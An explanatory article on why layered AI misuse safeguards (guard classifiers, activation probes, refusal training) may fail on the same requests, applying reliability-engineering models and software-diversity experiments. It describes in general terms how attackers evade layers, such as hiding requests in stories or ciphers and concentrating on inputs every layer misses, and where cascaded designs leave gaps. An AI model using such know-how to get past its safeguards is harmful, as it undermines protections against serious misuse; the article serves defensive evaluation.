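# Correlated failures in layered AI safeguards built from related models

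## What is a layered AI safeguard, and why should several layers be safer than one?

A layered AI safeguard is a set of protections used together on one language model, the kind of program that answers questions in ChatGPT or Claude. Developers use these protections to keep the model from helping with serious harm, such as making chemical weapons or attacking computer networks. No single protection is reliable enough, so developers run several at once, hoping that if one misses a harmful request, another will stop it.

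The whole group is a safeguard stack, and each protection in it is a layer. The model in the middle, which writes the answers, is the protected model. A stack fails when a harmful request gets a harmful answer, which is called a breach, or when a harmless request gets no answer, which is called a false refusal.

### Two requests and four layers

Two people might send requests to a simple AI system with four safeguard layers. The first wants a production route for a nerve agent and hides the request in a story about a retired chemist. The second is a student doing homework on why some pesticides and nerve agents block the same enzyme in the body.

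Both prompts go first to an input classifier. This is a guard classifier, a separate model that only labels text as allowed or forbidden. It reads just the prompt, since no answer exists yet, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the story gets 0.3 and the homework 0.4. Both pass, because the developer has set the stack to block anything above 0.5. The homework scores higher because it mentions nerve agents openly, while the story never uses the words.

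The second layer is the protected model's own training. The model has learned from many examples to help with chemistry homework and to refuse requests for weapons, so it begins to answer the student. But the story bears little resemblance to the requests it learned to refuse, so the training fails and the model starts writing the recipe.

A third layer, called a probe, runs while the model writes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input instead of the words. It can flag an exchange even when the prompt and answer look innocent, if the activations resemble those that harmful material produced when the developer trained the probe. Suppose that the resemblance is too weak for the story, and the probe's score stays below the threshold for a flag.

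The last layer is the output classifier, a guard classifier that reads the answer as it appears (in some systems together with the prompt) and can cut it off partway. It blocks the request because a list of reagents and temperatures is much easier to recognize than a story about a chemist. If this layer had also missed, the result would have been a breach. The student's homework gets through only if all four layers allow it.

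Several layers should be safer than one because they examine different things and have different weaknesses. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes several of these weaknesses. Rewording a request or breaking it into steps can get it past refusal training. A general language model used as a classifier can miss a harmful task spread over several innocent-looking prompts or accounts. Probes may generalize badly to examples more complex than those in their training data. Fixed pattern-matching rules are inexpensive and consistent but miss anything that depends on context. If each layer misses different requests, few requests will get past all of them.

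### From base model to assistant or classifier

In this example, the protected model is a language model, and both guard classifiers usually are too. Every language model starts as a large neural network that a developer trains to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any passage, including one on chemical synthesis, and has no particular tendency to refuse.

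Further training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer adjusts the numbers inside the existing network and does not build a new one. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods, which developers usually combine:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good behavior, refusals among them, and trains the model to imitate them.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and their preferences become a reward that further training pushes the model to earn.
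- In the third method another AI system supplies much of the feedback, working from a written set of principles.

All of this changes the model's behavior more than its abilities. The Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the refusals. The model still knows the chemistry, which is one good reason not to rely on refusals alone.

A guard classifier can be made from the same kind of base model through different training. The developer supplies texts labeled as allowed or forbidden, usually according to a written policy, and trains the network to output the probability that a new text is forbidden. For the classifiers in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules and generated artificial training examples from it. A developer can also skip the extra training and ask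 a language model whether a text is harmful. This model may even be a second copy of the protected model.

A probe has no base model of its own. Its only input is the protected model's activations, so developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of that model.

### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

The idea of using several imperfect barriers is much older than AI. It is usually called defense in depth, a term from military strategy. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea for reactors, where a cooling system, an automatic shutdown and a sealed building each help keep a fault from becoming a disaster.

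The best-known picture of the idea comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, later suggested the comparison with cheese.

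*Human error* (Reason, 2000), published in a medical journal, gave the version that became famous. It compares each defense in a hazardous system to a slice of Swiss cheese. A slice might be an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a surgeon, a pilot or a written procedure. The holes are weaknesses in that defense, and unlike the holes in real cheese they are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice normally does no damage. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and leave a clear path from the hazard to the victim.

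Reason used the picture to explain accidents in organizations and to criticize the habit of blaming whoever was closest to the disaster. He argued that some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or a badly designed alarm, which can result from management decisions made years earlier. The practical point for Reason was that managers can find and fix latent conditions before an accident happens.

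People who apply this picture to AI safeguards often assume that the holes in different slices are in unrelated places, so they will seldom line up and each new slice makes a breach much less likely. This is an assumption of independence, which means that one layer's failure on an input does not change the chance of another's failure. Reason did not state this assumption in his article, and some of what he wrote suggests otherwise. He wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and tend to recur in patterns. At Chernobyl, one of his examples, a single cause opened several holes, because the operators switched off one safety system after another.

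Reason bears some of the blame for the misreading, though. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, explained the model as one in which holes open and close at random and line up by chance. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson went further and criticized the model itself for assuming that barriers are independent. Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason by arguing that his critics look only at the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignore his other versions, one of which has a separate path for the direct effect of management decisions on the defenses. They also quote Reason's view that he never meant the drawing as a testable scientific model. Their defense seems fair, but a loose picture is a poor basis for claims about how rarely a stack of safeguards will fail. Such claims need evidence about the holes in the layers.

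*Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), warns that safeguards may look independent when they are not. Its example is surgery on the wrong side of the body, which three checks are meant to prevent: the markings on the X-ray, the surgeon's signature on the patient's skin at their first meeting, and a last look at the records in the operating room. A single emergency can defeat all three. A hurried technician may mislabel the film, the patient may be unconscious, so nobody signs the skin, and the surgeon may see the patient for the first time on the operating table. Engineers call the failure of several components through one shared cause a common-cause failure. AHRQ considers it distressingly common for failures to coincide this way in health care.

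AI safeguards also face people who are trying to defeat them, whereas most hospital accidents, such as amputating the wrong leg, happen without anyone intending them. A person who wants a nerve agent can keep rewording a request until one version gets past every layer.

### The veto rule and its price

The four-layer example used a veto rule, which let any single layer block a request. This is the strictest way to combine layers for catching harm, because a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it. But the rule is hard on people like the student. Every layer blocks some harmless requests by mistake, and under a veto rule the other layers can't reverse the block, however confidently they would have allowed the request.

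The number of harmless requests that a stack of layers wrongly stops depends on whether the layers make their mistakes on the same requests. Suppose each of four layers wrongly stops 5 harmless requests in every 1,000. If they never stop the same ones, the stack turns away 20 in every 1,000. If they always stop the same ones, it turns away 5. A developer therefore wants the layers' mistakes to overlap on harmless requests, but not on harmful ones.

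Even a small rise in the refusal rate affects many queries at the scale of a commercial service. Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the system's successor, both increases made the first version less practical to deploy.

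In the newer system, the first stage no longer blocks exchanges on its own. A probe screens all traffic and sends anything it flags to a second stage, where a probe and a stronger classifier together make the final judgment. The first stage can therefore be more sensitive, because a false alarm there uses only some computing time and the user never notices it. Over a month of traffic to one of its models, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, and it puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

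The drawback of this design is that the stronger classifier never examines a harmful exchange if the first probe finds nothing suspicious in it. Only the model's own refusal training is then left to stop it. Under a full veto rule, the classifier could block the exchange even if the probe missed it, but it would have to run on every exchange.

Developers can also make a layer block less often by raising the threshold at which it objects, but then it misses more harm. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an inherent trade-off, in which detectors that catch more harm also tend to refuse too many legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the GPT-6 Astra model, warns users that extra checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer networks.

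### Layering as stated policy

Leading developers now say they layer their safeguards, despite the drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in June 2025 that they typically use several measures "as complementary layers of protection" and do not rely on any single one. In September 2026, OpenAI described its approach to misuse, which combines trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection to find and disrupt abuse after it happens. With GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, it had also added classifiers that read the model's activations.

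The same thinking applies when the model itself does something nobody authorized. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, describes the model's training as the main protection against such behavior and monitoring as an additional layer.

Anthropic says that in its tests, the probe and the external classifier each appeared to catch things the other could not. This is the right kind of claim to justify using several layers, although the company's announcement includes no figure for how often both miss the same exchange. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing safeguards both individually and in combination, because a combined test can expose weaknesses in components that work correctly alone.

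OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts built to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers have to catch the 8.5% that Astra doesn't refuse. A classifier's average performance over all harmful requests may not predict how well it does on these, because whatever got them past the refusal training may also get them past the classifier. A developer can test, replace or switch off each layer separately, but the layers may not fail independently.

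## How much protection does correlation take away?

Suppose a developer has ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. Dung and Mai (2025) use this case in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to show how much depends on correlation. If the techniques fail independently, the chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection. Safeguard stacks probably fall somewhere in between, but that range is too wide to help a developer. Reliability engineers worked on the same problem for decades before chatbots existed, and most of the useful theory comes from them.

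### Two layers, one request

Suppose a guard classifier and a probe examine the same harmful requests. For each request, the developer records a 1 for a layer that misses it and a 0 for a layer that catches it. The classifier's miss rate is p₁ and the probe's is p₂. If the two layers fail independently, the share of requests that both miss is p₁p₂.

If they don't, the true share differs from p₁p₂ by an amount that statisticians call the covariance. It is positive when the layers tend to miss the same requests and negative when they tend to miss different ones. Its size also depends on how often the layers miss anything at all, so to get a number that doesn't, one divides it by the standard deviations of the two records. For a list of ones and zeros in which a share p are ones, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The result of the division is the failure correlation:

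φ = (share both miss − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging this gives the joint failure rate:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of safeguards around a language model. The formula is exact only for two layers that judge the same input. Deployed layers often run one after another, and a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds text to it changes the next layer's input.

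If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, p₁p₂ is 1% and the square root is 9%. With φ at 0.3, the share that both miss is 1% + 0.3 × 9%, or 3.7%.

| φ | Harmful requests that both layers miss | Share of the classifier's misses that the probe also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a φ of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of breaches, and the effect is much larger for better layers. If each layer misses only 1% of requests, multiplying the miss rates gives one request in 10,000 missed by both, while the formula with φ at 0.3 gives about 31. This happens because p₁p₂ shrinks with the square of the miss rate, whereas the correlation term shrinks only in proportion to it.

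The probe helps even when its failures correlate with the classifier's. With φ at 0.6, adding the probe cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 in every 1,000 to 64. If the two layers failed independently, the number would fall to 10. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an extra layer always reduces breaches if it blocks anything that the existing layer admits. The 36 fewer breaches have to be weighed against the extra false refusals, which correlation reduces a little. If two layers each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, a veto rule blocks 9.75% of them under independence and 6.9% when φ is 0.6.

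A published φ is hard to interpret, or to compare across pairs, without the two miss rates, because φ can reach 1 only when they are equal. Suppose that the probe misses 1% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10%, including every request that the probe misses. The overlap is then as large as it can be, and the classifier adds no protection. But φ is only 0.009 / √(0.09 × 0.0099), or 0.30, the same value that meant a moderate overlap in the table.

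Pairwise correlations are also not enough for a stack of three or more layers, because the φ of every pair may not determine how often all the layers fail at once. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted that any single correlation number could capture the problem, since the chance of failing together probably varies from one input to the next, and they built their model around that variation.

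### Some requests are hard for every layer

Eckhardt and Lee wrote for NASA, where engineers wanted to make flight-control software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The system would run all the versions and take a majority vote. The engineers hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would write programs that failed independently, but an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon contradicted this.

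The central quantity in the model is difficulty, θ(x), the probability that a program picked at random from all the programs teams might have written fails on input x. For safeguards, the equivalent population might be all the guard classifiers that different teams would train to enforce the same policy. The difficulty of a harmful request is then the share of those classifiers that would miss it.

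Now pick two classifiers at random, with no influence of either on the other. On a given request x, each misses with probability θ(x), so both miss with probability θ(x)². For that one request they really are independent. To get the overall rate, average θ(x)² over all the requests that arrive. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance:

share both miss = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

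Multiplication gives the square of the average. The variance can't be negative, so multiplication never overstates the danger, and it is correct only if every request is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered that unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate the result with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance of two tails. The true chance is 26%, the average of 16% under the first condition and 36% under the second, even though the coins are connected only by the condition they share.

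For safeguards, the spread in difficulty could be far wider than 40% to 60%. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard to catch and get past each layer 90% of the time, while the other 90% are easy to catch and get past each layer 1% of the time. A single layer then misses 9.9% of harmful requests.

| Number of layers | Breach rate predicted by multiplication | Breach rate with varying difficulty |
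|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.98% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.097% | 7.3% |
| 10 | about 1 in 11 billion | 3.5% |

Two layers almost eliminate breaches on the easy requests, but 81% of the hard ones still get past both. Those account for nearly all of the 8.1% of requests that breach both layers. A third layer mostly blocks requests that the first two already block. The failure correlation between any two of these layers is 0.80, although they share no parts, data or designers.

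The reason is that a miss by one layer is evidence that the request is hard. Before either layer runs, a request has a 10% chance of being hard. Once one layer has missed it, the chance is 91%, so the other layer will probably miss it too. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes the same reasoning for two pumps in an emergency cooling system, using a hardware model that an engineer named Hughes developed separately. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too.

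Correlation can take away much of the protection even when the average failure rate is low. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example in which programs never fail on 99% of inputs, and the probability of failure on each of the rest ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, programs decide by majority vote, each fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal is fewer than one system failure in a billion inputs. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but the system needs seventeen because some inputs are harder than others.

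The model's results are averages over all the pairs that a method could produce, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a developer has to measure the pair actually in use. They also doubt that anyone could estimate difficulty for a new software project, because this would take many separately written programs. It may be easier for AI, since training twenty guard classifiers costs much less than writing twenty flight-control systems.

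The other limit is that Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes classifiers fail independently on each request, which is optimistic. Two classifiers built from the same base model may both inherit a blind spot that classifiers from other base models would not have. The variance argument then applies again, this time to differences between base models, and the probability that both miss a given request is higher than θ(x)². For layers with shared parts, the result is therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

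### Layers built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every version comes from the same population, so an input that is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed this assumption. If a developer builds layer A by one method and layer B by another, each method has its own difficulties, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). Both layers miss request x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over requests gives:

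share both miss = (average θ_A)(average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the requests that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the two fail on the same request less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of harmful requests are hidden in stories and half are encoded, for example with a cipher. Method A produces layers that miss 18% of the stories and 2% of the encoded requests. Method B produces the reverse, so every layer misses 10% overall. If both layers are built by method A, 1.64% of requests get past both, which is worse than the 1% expected under independence. With one layer of each kind, 0.36% get past both.

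Littlewood and Miller also proved results about how to spread methods over a larger stack. Under a veto rule, where one working layer is enough, a five-layer stack drawing on three equally good methods (A, B and C) is better with two layers built with A, two with B and one with C than with three built with A. This result does not carry over to majority voting, where mixing methods can even make a system less reliable.

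A different second layer can protect less than a second copy of the first if it performs poorly. Suppose B in the example is replaced with a layer that misses 10% of the stories and 90% of the coded requests. This layer catches more of the stories, where A is weakest, but is itself weak on the coded requests. Together, A and this layer miss 1.8%, slightly more than the 1.64% for two copies of A. The opposite mistake is to choose the two layers with the best individual results, because they may share a weakness.

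Littlewood and Miller found a negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one" and saw no way at the time to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. Later experiments on methods for finding software faults did show better results than independence would predict. Still, it is safer to use the Littlewood–Miller model as an argument for mixing methods, and the model doesn't justify treating the product of miss rates as a cautious estimate.

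### A fixed share of shared failures

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hardware often use a simpler tool called the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β of a component's failures come from a common cause that disables all similar components at once, and the rest are independent.

Suppose that two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and that β is 0.1. A common cause makes both layers miss the same 0.1% of requests. Each layer misses another 0.9% independently, so both miss a further 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, by chance. The total is 0.108%, nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all misses were independent. More layers of the same kind could remove the 0.008% but not the 0.1%. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, by contrast, each new layer still catches a few more of the hard requests.

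Littlewood reports values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware, based on limited data. He gives the example of a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 1.8% of the time. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each would have to fail less than 0.5% of the time.

Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve. Suppose the developer in the example fixes most of the independent misses, cutting them from 0.9% to 0.1%, but never finds the common cause. Each layer's miss rate falls fivefold, from 1% to 0.2%, but the rate at which both layers miss falls only from 0.108% to 0.100%. A developer who kept using a β of 0.1 would estimate that joint rate at about 0.02%, because β has actually risen to 0.5. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether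 β rises like this in practice. For AI safeguards, a rising β seems at least as plausible as a constant one, because the failures that show up in tests of one layer are the easiest for its developers to fix.

### When an opponent chooses the requests

All these models average over the inputs that a system receives. In a reactor or an aircraft, those inputs come from physical events, but attackers choose the inputs they send to an AI safeguard.

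Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that the models still apply. Some security specialists had objected that attacks are deliberate and so not a matter of probability. They reply that an attacker may know what he will do next, but the defender doesn't and has to judge how likely the next attack is to succeed. Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. If P(x) is the probability that the next attack is x, the chance that both detectors miss it is the sum of P(x)θ_A(x)θ_B(x) over all possible attacks. This is the Littlewood–Miller formula with attacks in place of inputs.

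The formula is sound, but P(x), the mix of attacks, is not fixed. Littlewood and Strigini note that it is "under the control of attackers". The miss rates and the covariance all depend on P(x), so every value that a developer measures on one mix can change when attackers change their habits, even if the layers stay the same.

In the case with 10% hard requests, two layers missed 8.1%. If attackers learn which requests are hard and send only those, the same two layers miss 81%, and adding a third lowers this only to 73%. φ nevertheless falls from 0.80 to zero, because the requests no longer vary in difficulty and the layers now fail independently. A low φ is therefore reassuring only when miss rates are also low, and only for the mix of requests used to measure it.

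The beta-factor model has a similar problem. A β of 0.1 means that, in some past set of failures, one in ten had a common cause. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders find a hole, they may use it intensively until someone closes it. If the hole goes through every layer, most new failures will have that cause, and β will rise toward 1.

Layers with opposite strengths hold up better. In the example with stories and coded requests, the mixed pair misses 0.36% of each kind, so attackers gain nothing by switching between them. They might gain a lot by putting a coded request inside a story, a combination that the developer's figures don't cover. But attackers can't combine tricks without limit. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that making a prompt fluent to get it past a filter for strange text doesn't help it pass a classifier that looks at meaning.

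Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's thirteen root name servers, which help computers find the right address for a website, to show that the correlation between failures depends on the threat. One working server is enough to provide the service. Fires and floods at different sites are close to independent, so thirteen servers are an excellent defense against them. If each server has its own well-chosen password, an intruder has to do roughly thirteen times the work to enter them all. But if the servers run software with the same back door, an intruder who finds it can enter them all with hardly any extra effort.

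Littlewood and Strigini distinguish ways of making defenses differ by how much the designer knows about the threats. A designer who only keeps two defenses apart, with different teams or different power supplies, can at best hope that they fail independently. Forcing the teams to use different methods makes negative correlation possible in principle. A designer who knows what each defense is weak against can go further and tailor the defenses to one another. In defense in depth, Littlewood and Strigini write, tailoring requires each successive layer to be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. For an AI stack, this would mean choosing an output classifier for how well it handles the requests that defeat refusal training, even if another classifier has a better overall score.

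They also recommend measuring defenses separately for each type of attack. If at least one of two layers has about the same miss rate on every attack of a given type, the developer can multiply the two miss rates within that type, even though multiplying the overall averages would be wrong. If neither layer is that consistent, the pair still cannot miss a larger share of that type than the better layer misses alone, whether or not the layers fail independently. For the stories and coded requests, the joint miss rate is therefore at most 2% on either type.

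Littlewood and Strigini then average these figures over the expected mix of attacks. Against attackers who can choose the type, the worst figure is more useful. In the case with hard and easy requests, the average bound is 9.9%, which seems tolerable, but the bound for the hard requests is 90%. The worst figure doesn't depend on the mix, but it does depend on the list of types. An attacker can search within a type for the requests that work best, or invent a type that nobody has tested.

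## What happened when engineers tested whether separately built programs fail independently?

Eckhardt and Lee explained why programs that share no parts might still fail on the same inputs, but their model doesn't predict how often real programs do. The best-known measurement comes from an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it with one another.

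Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) used the students' programs to test N-version programming, in which several programs are written separately to one specification and a voter passes on the majority's answer. Supporters of the method expected large savings, and someone had even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. If versions failed independently, each could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because the vote would mask most individual failures.

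Engineers already relied on pairs of programs. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Around Gothenburg, the Swedish railways turned signals red when the outputs of two programs differed. Both arrangements were safe only if the two programs rarely made the same mistake at once.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

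The students' program was part of an imaginary missile defense system. It read radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and then decided whether to launch an interceptor. Along the way it produced 241 yes-or-no results. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal.

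Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging. A finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson drew different cases for each program, because a common test might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had undergone several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

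The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But they tended to fail on the same inputs.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs in all. To see how many to expect under independence, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. The chance that no program fails on a given input is then:

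P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

They calculated P₁, the chance that exactly one program fails, in a similar way. The chance of a joint failure is the remainder, 1 − P₀ − P₁. If the programs failed independently, the failure rates in their table would produce about 127 joint failures over a million inputs, a figure also given in a recent Shape of Code blog post, *Reliability via N-version programming?* The students' programs had ten times as many. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

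Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a teacher or textbook shared within one university doesn't explain this. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Using the Irvine program to check the Virginia program would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures. Even so, φ for the pair is only 0.59, because their failure rates differ so much.

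### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one case, students had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle the points form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they lie on a line, but more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

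Four other programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact mathematics, but computers round numbers, so it can give a wrong answer in borderline cases. The mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but mostly on different inputs, and it made programs fail together on only eight.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult in several parts of the solution at once. So a developer who finds a different weakness in each of two safeguard layers can't conclude that the layers will miss different requests.

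Knight and Leveson suggested that so many faults appeared in more than one program because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suspected that compilers and tests remove faults found in only one program first, since a typing error is easier to catch than a misunderstanding of geometry. They doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

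### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point, with some irritation, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that the students hadn't really done N-version programming. He called their process casual and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition and that their programs were better than his UCLA group's. Single programs failed on 27% of inputs in one UCLA experiment and on 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's, though they granted that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult.

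The critics also cited a later UCLA study, in which teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares the programs' outputs, not their faults, and that the study's published reports contained no test of whether failures coincided. They also noted that tests after acceptance found five more faults, including another identical pair. This fits their suspicion that shared faults survive testing, but five faults are too few to settle it.

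Another complaint was that the students' task, with its 6-page specification, left little room for different designs. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, but according to Knight and Leveson, it was that long because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room than the students had.

The former student Mark Joseph objected to the definition of failure. If two of three programs are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and gives no answer, which he didn't count as a wrong result. Knight and Leveson thought that a system that gives no answer when it should give one has also failed. Their argument is stronger, and the issue hardly arises for guard classifiers. A classifier that can only choose between allowed and forbidden can be wrong about a request in only one way, so two such classifiers that are both wrong always agree.

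The strongest support for the original result comes from a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities. The team that analyzed the results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and it included one of the critics, John Kelly. The programmers used a method closely related to the one in the later UCLA study.

The critics were right that the evidence came from students and small programs, although the most experienced student, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made mistakes that others shared. But Knight and Leveson had claimed less than their critics supposed, since they limited their conclusion to one program and never said that N-version programming was useless. In their data, groups of three versions with a majority vote failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single versions.

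### The same task for AI coding agents

Coding agents, tools that let a language model write, run and correct code, have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The agents ran 23 language models between them, and each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 combinations.

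Ron and colleagues kept the 200-case acceptance test, and 48 programs passed it. Of the 21 rejected combinations, 12 never produced the required program, 5 produced one that crashed immediately, and only 4 produced one that ran but gave wrong answers. Of the 48 programs that passed, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, which is 29.2 standard deviations above the 115.36 expected if failures were independent.

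That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but this count includes each input once, whether two programs failed on it or twenty. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on the remaining ten. Within each programming language, joint failures occurred on exactly 419 inputs. The pattern also correctly predicts that 5,452 three-program groups would produce a wrong majority vote on at least one input. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input. Pairs of the students' programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence would predict, and pairs of the agents' programs about 550 times as often.

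The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so the program may wrongly decide they don't fit.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems too strong, because their analysis shows that most failures came from the circle mistake, and the specification isn't ambiguous on that point. They did find an ambiguity in two other conditions, which allow two ways of measuring an angle that give slightly different results after rounding. That ambiguity affected programs from one Gemini model. According to the Shape of Code post, people often blame the shared specification for common mistakes, but its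 author knows of no published study that has tested this.

### Changing the agent, the model or the language

Using different programming languages did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues found 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, which gives a φ of 1.

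Changing the agent helped somewhat more. Among pairs of failing programs from the same agent, 65% had identical failures and 12% had a φ of zero or below. For pairs from different agents, the figures were 55% and 32%. Each agent ran its own set of models, so this comparison can't separate the agent's effect from the model's. It also leaves out the programs that never failed, including every Codex program that passed the acceptance test.

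In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. For groups of three solutions, they divided the improvement from majority voting by the improvement it would have given if the solutions had failed independently.

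| What varied | Share of the possible gain when all three are the same | Share when they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models mattered most, but even then voting achieved less than half of what would be possible if the models failed independently. The best pair of models gave fully correct results 97% of the time, while the best single model, GPT-OSS, did so 98% of the time. A developer with one clearly superior model might therefore get better results by using it alone than by letting weaker models outvote it.

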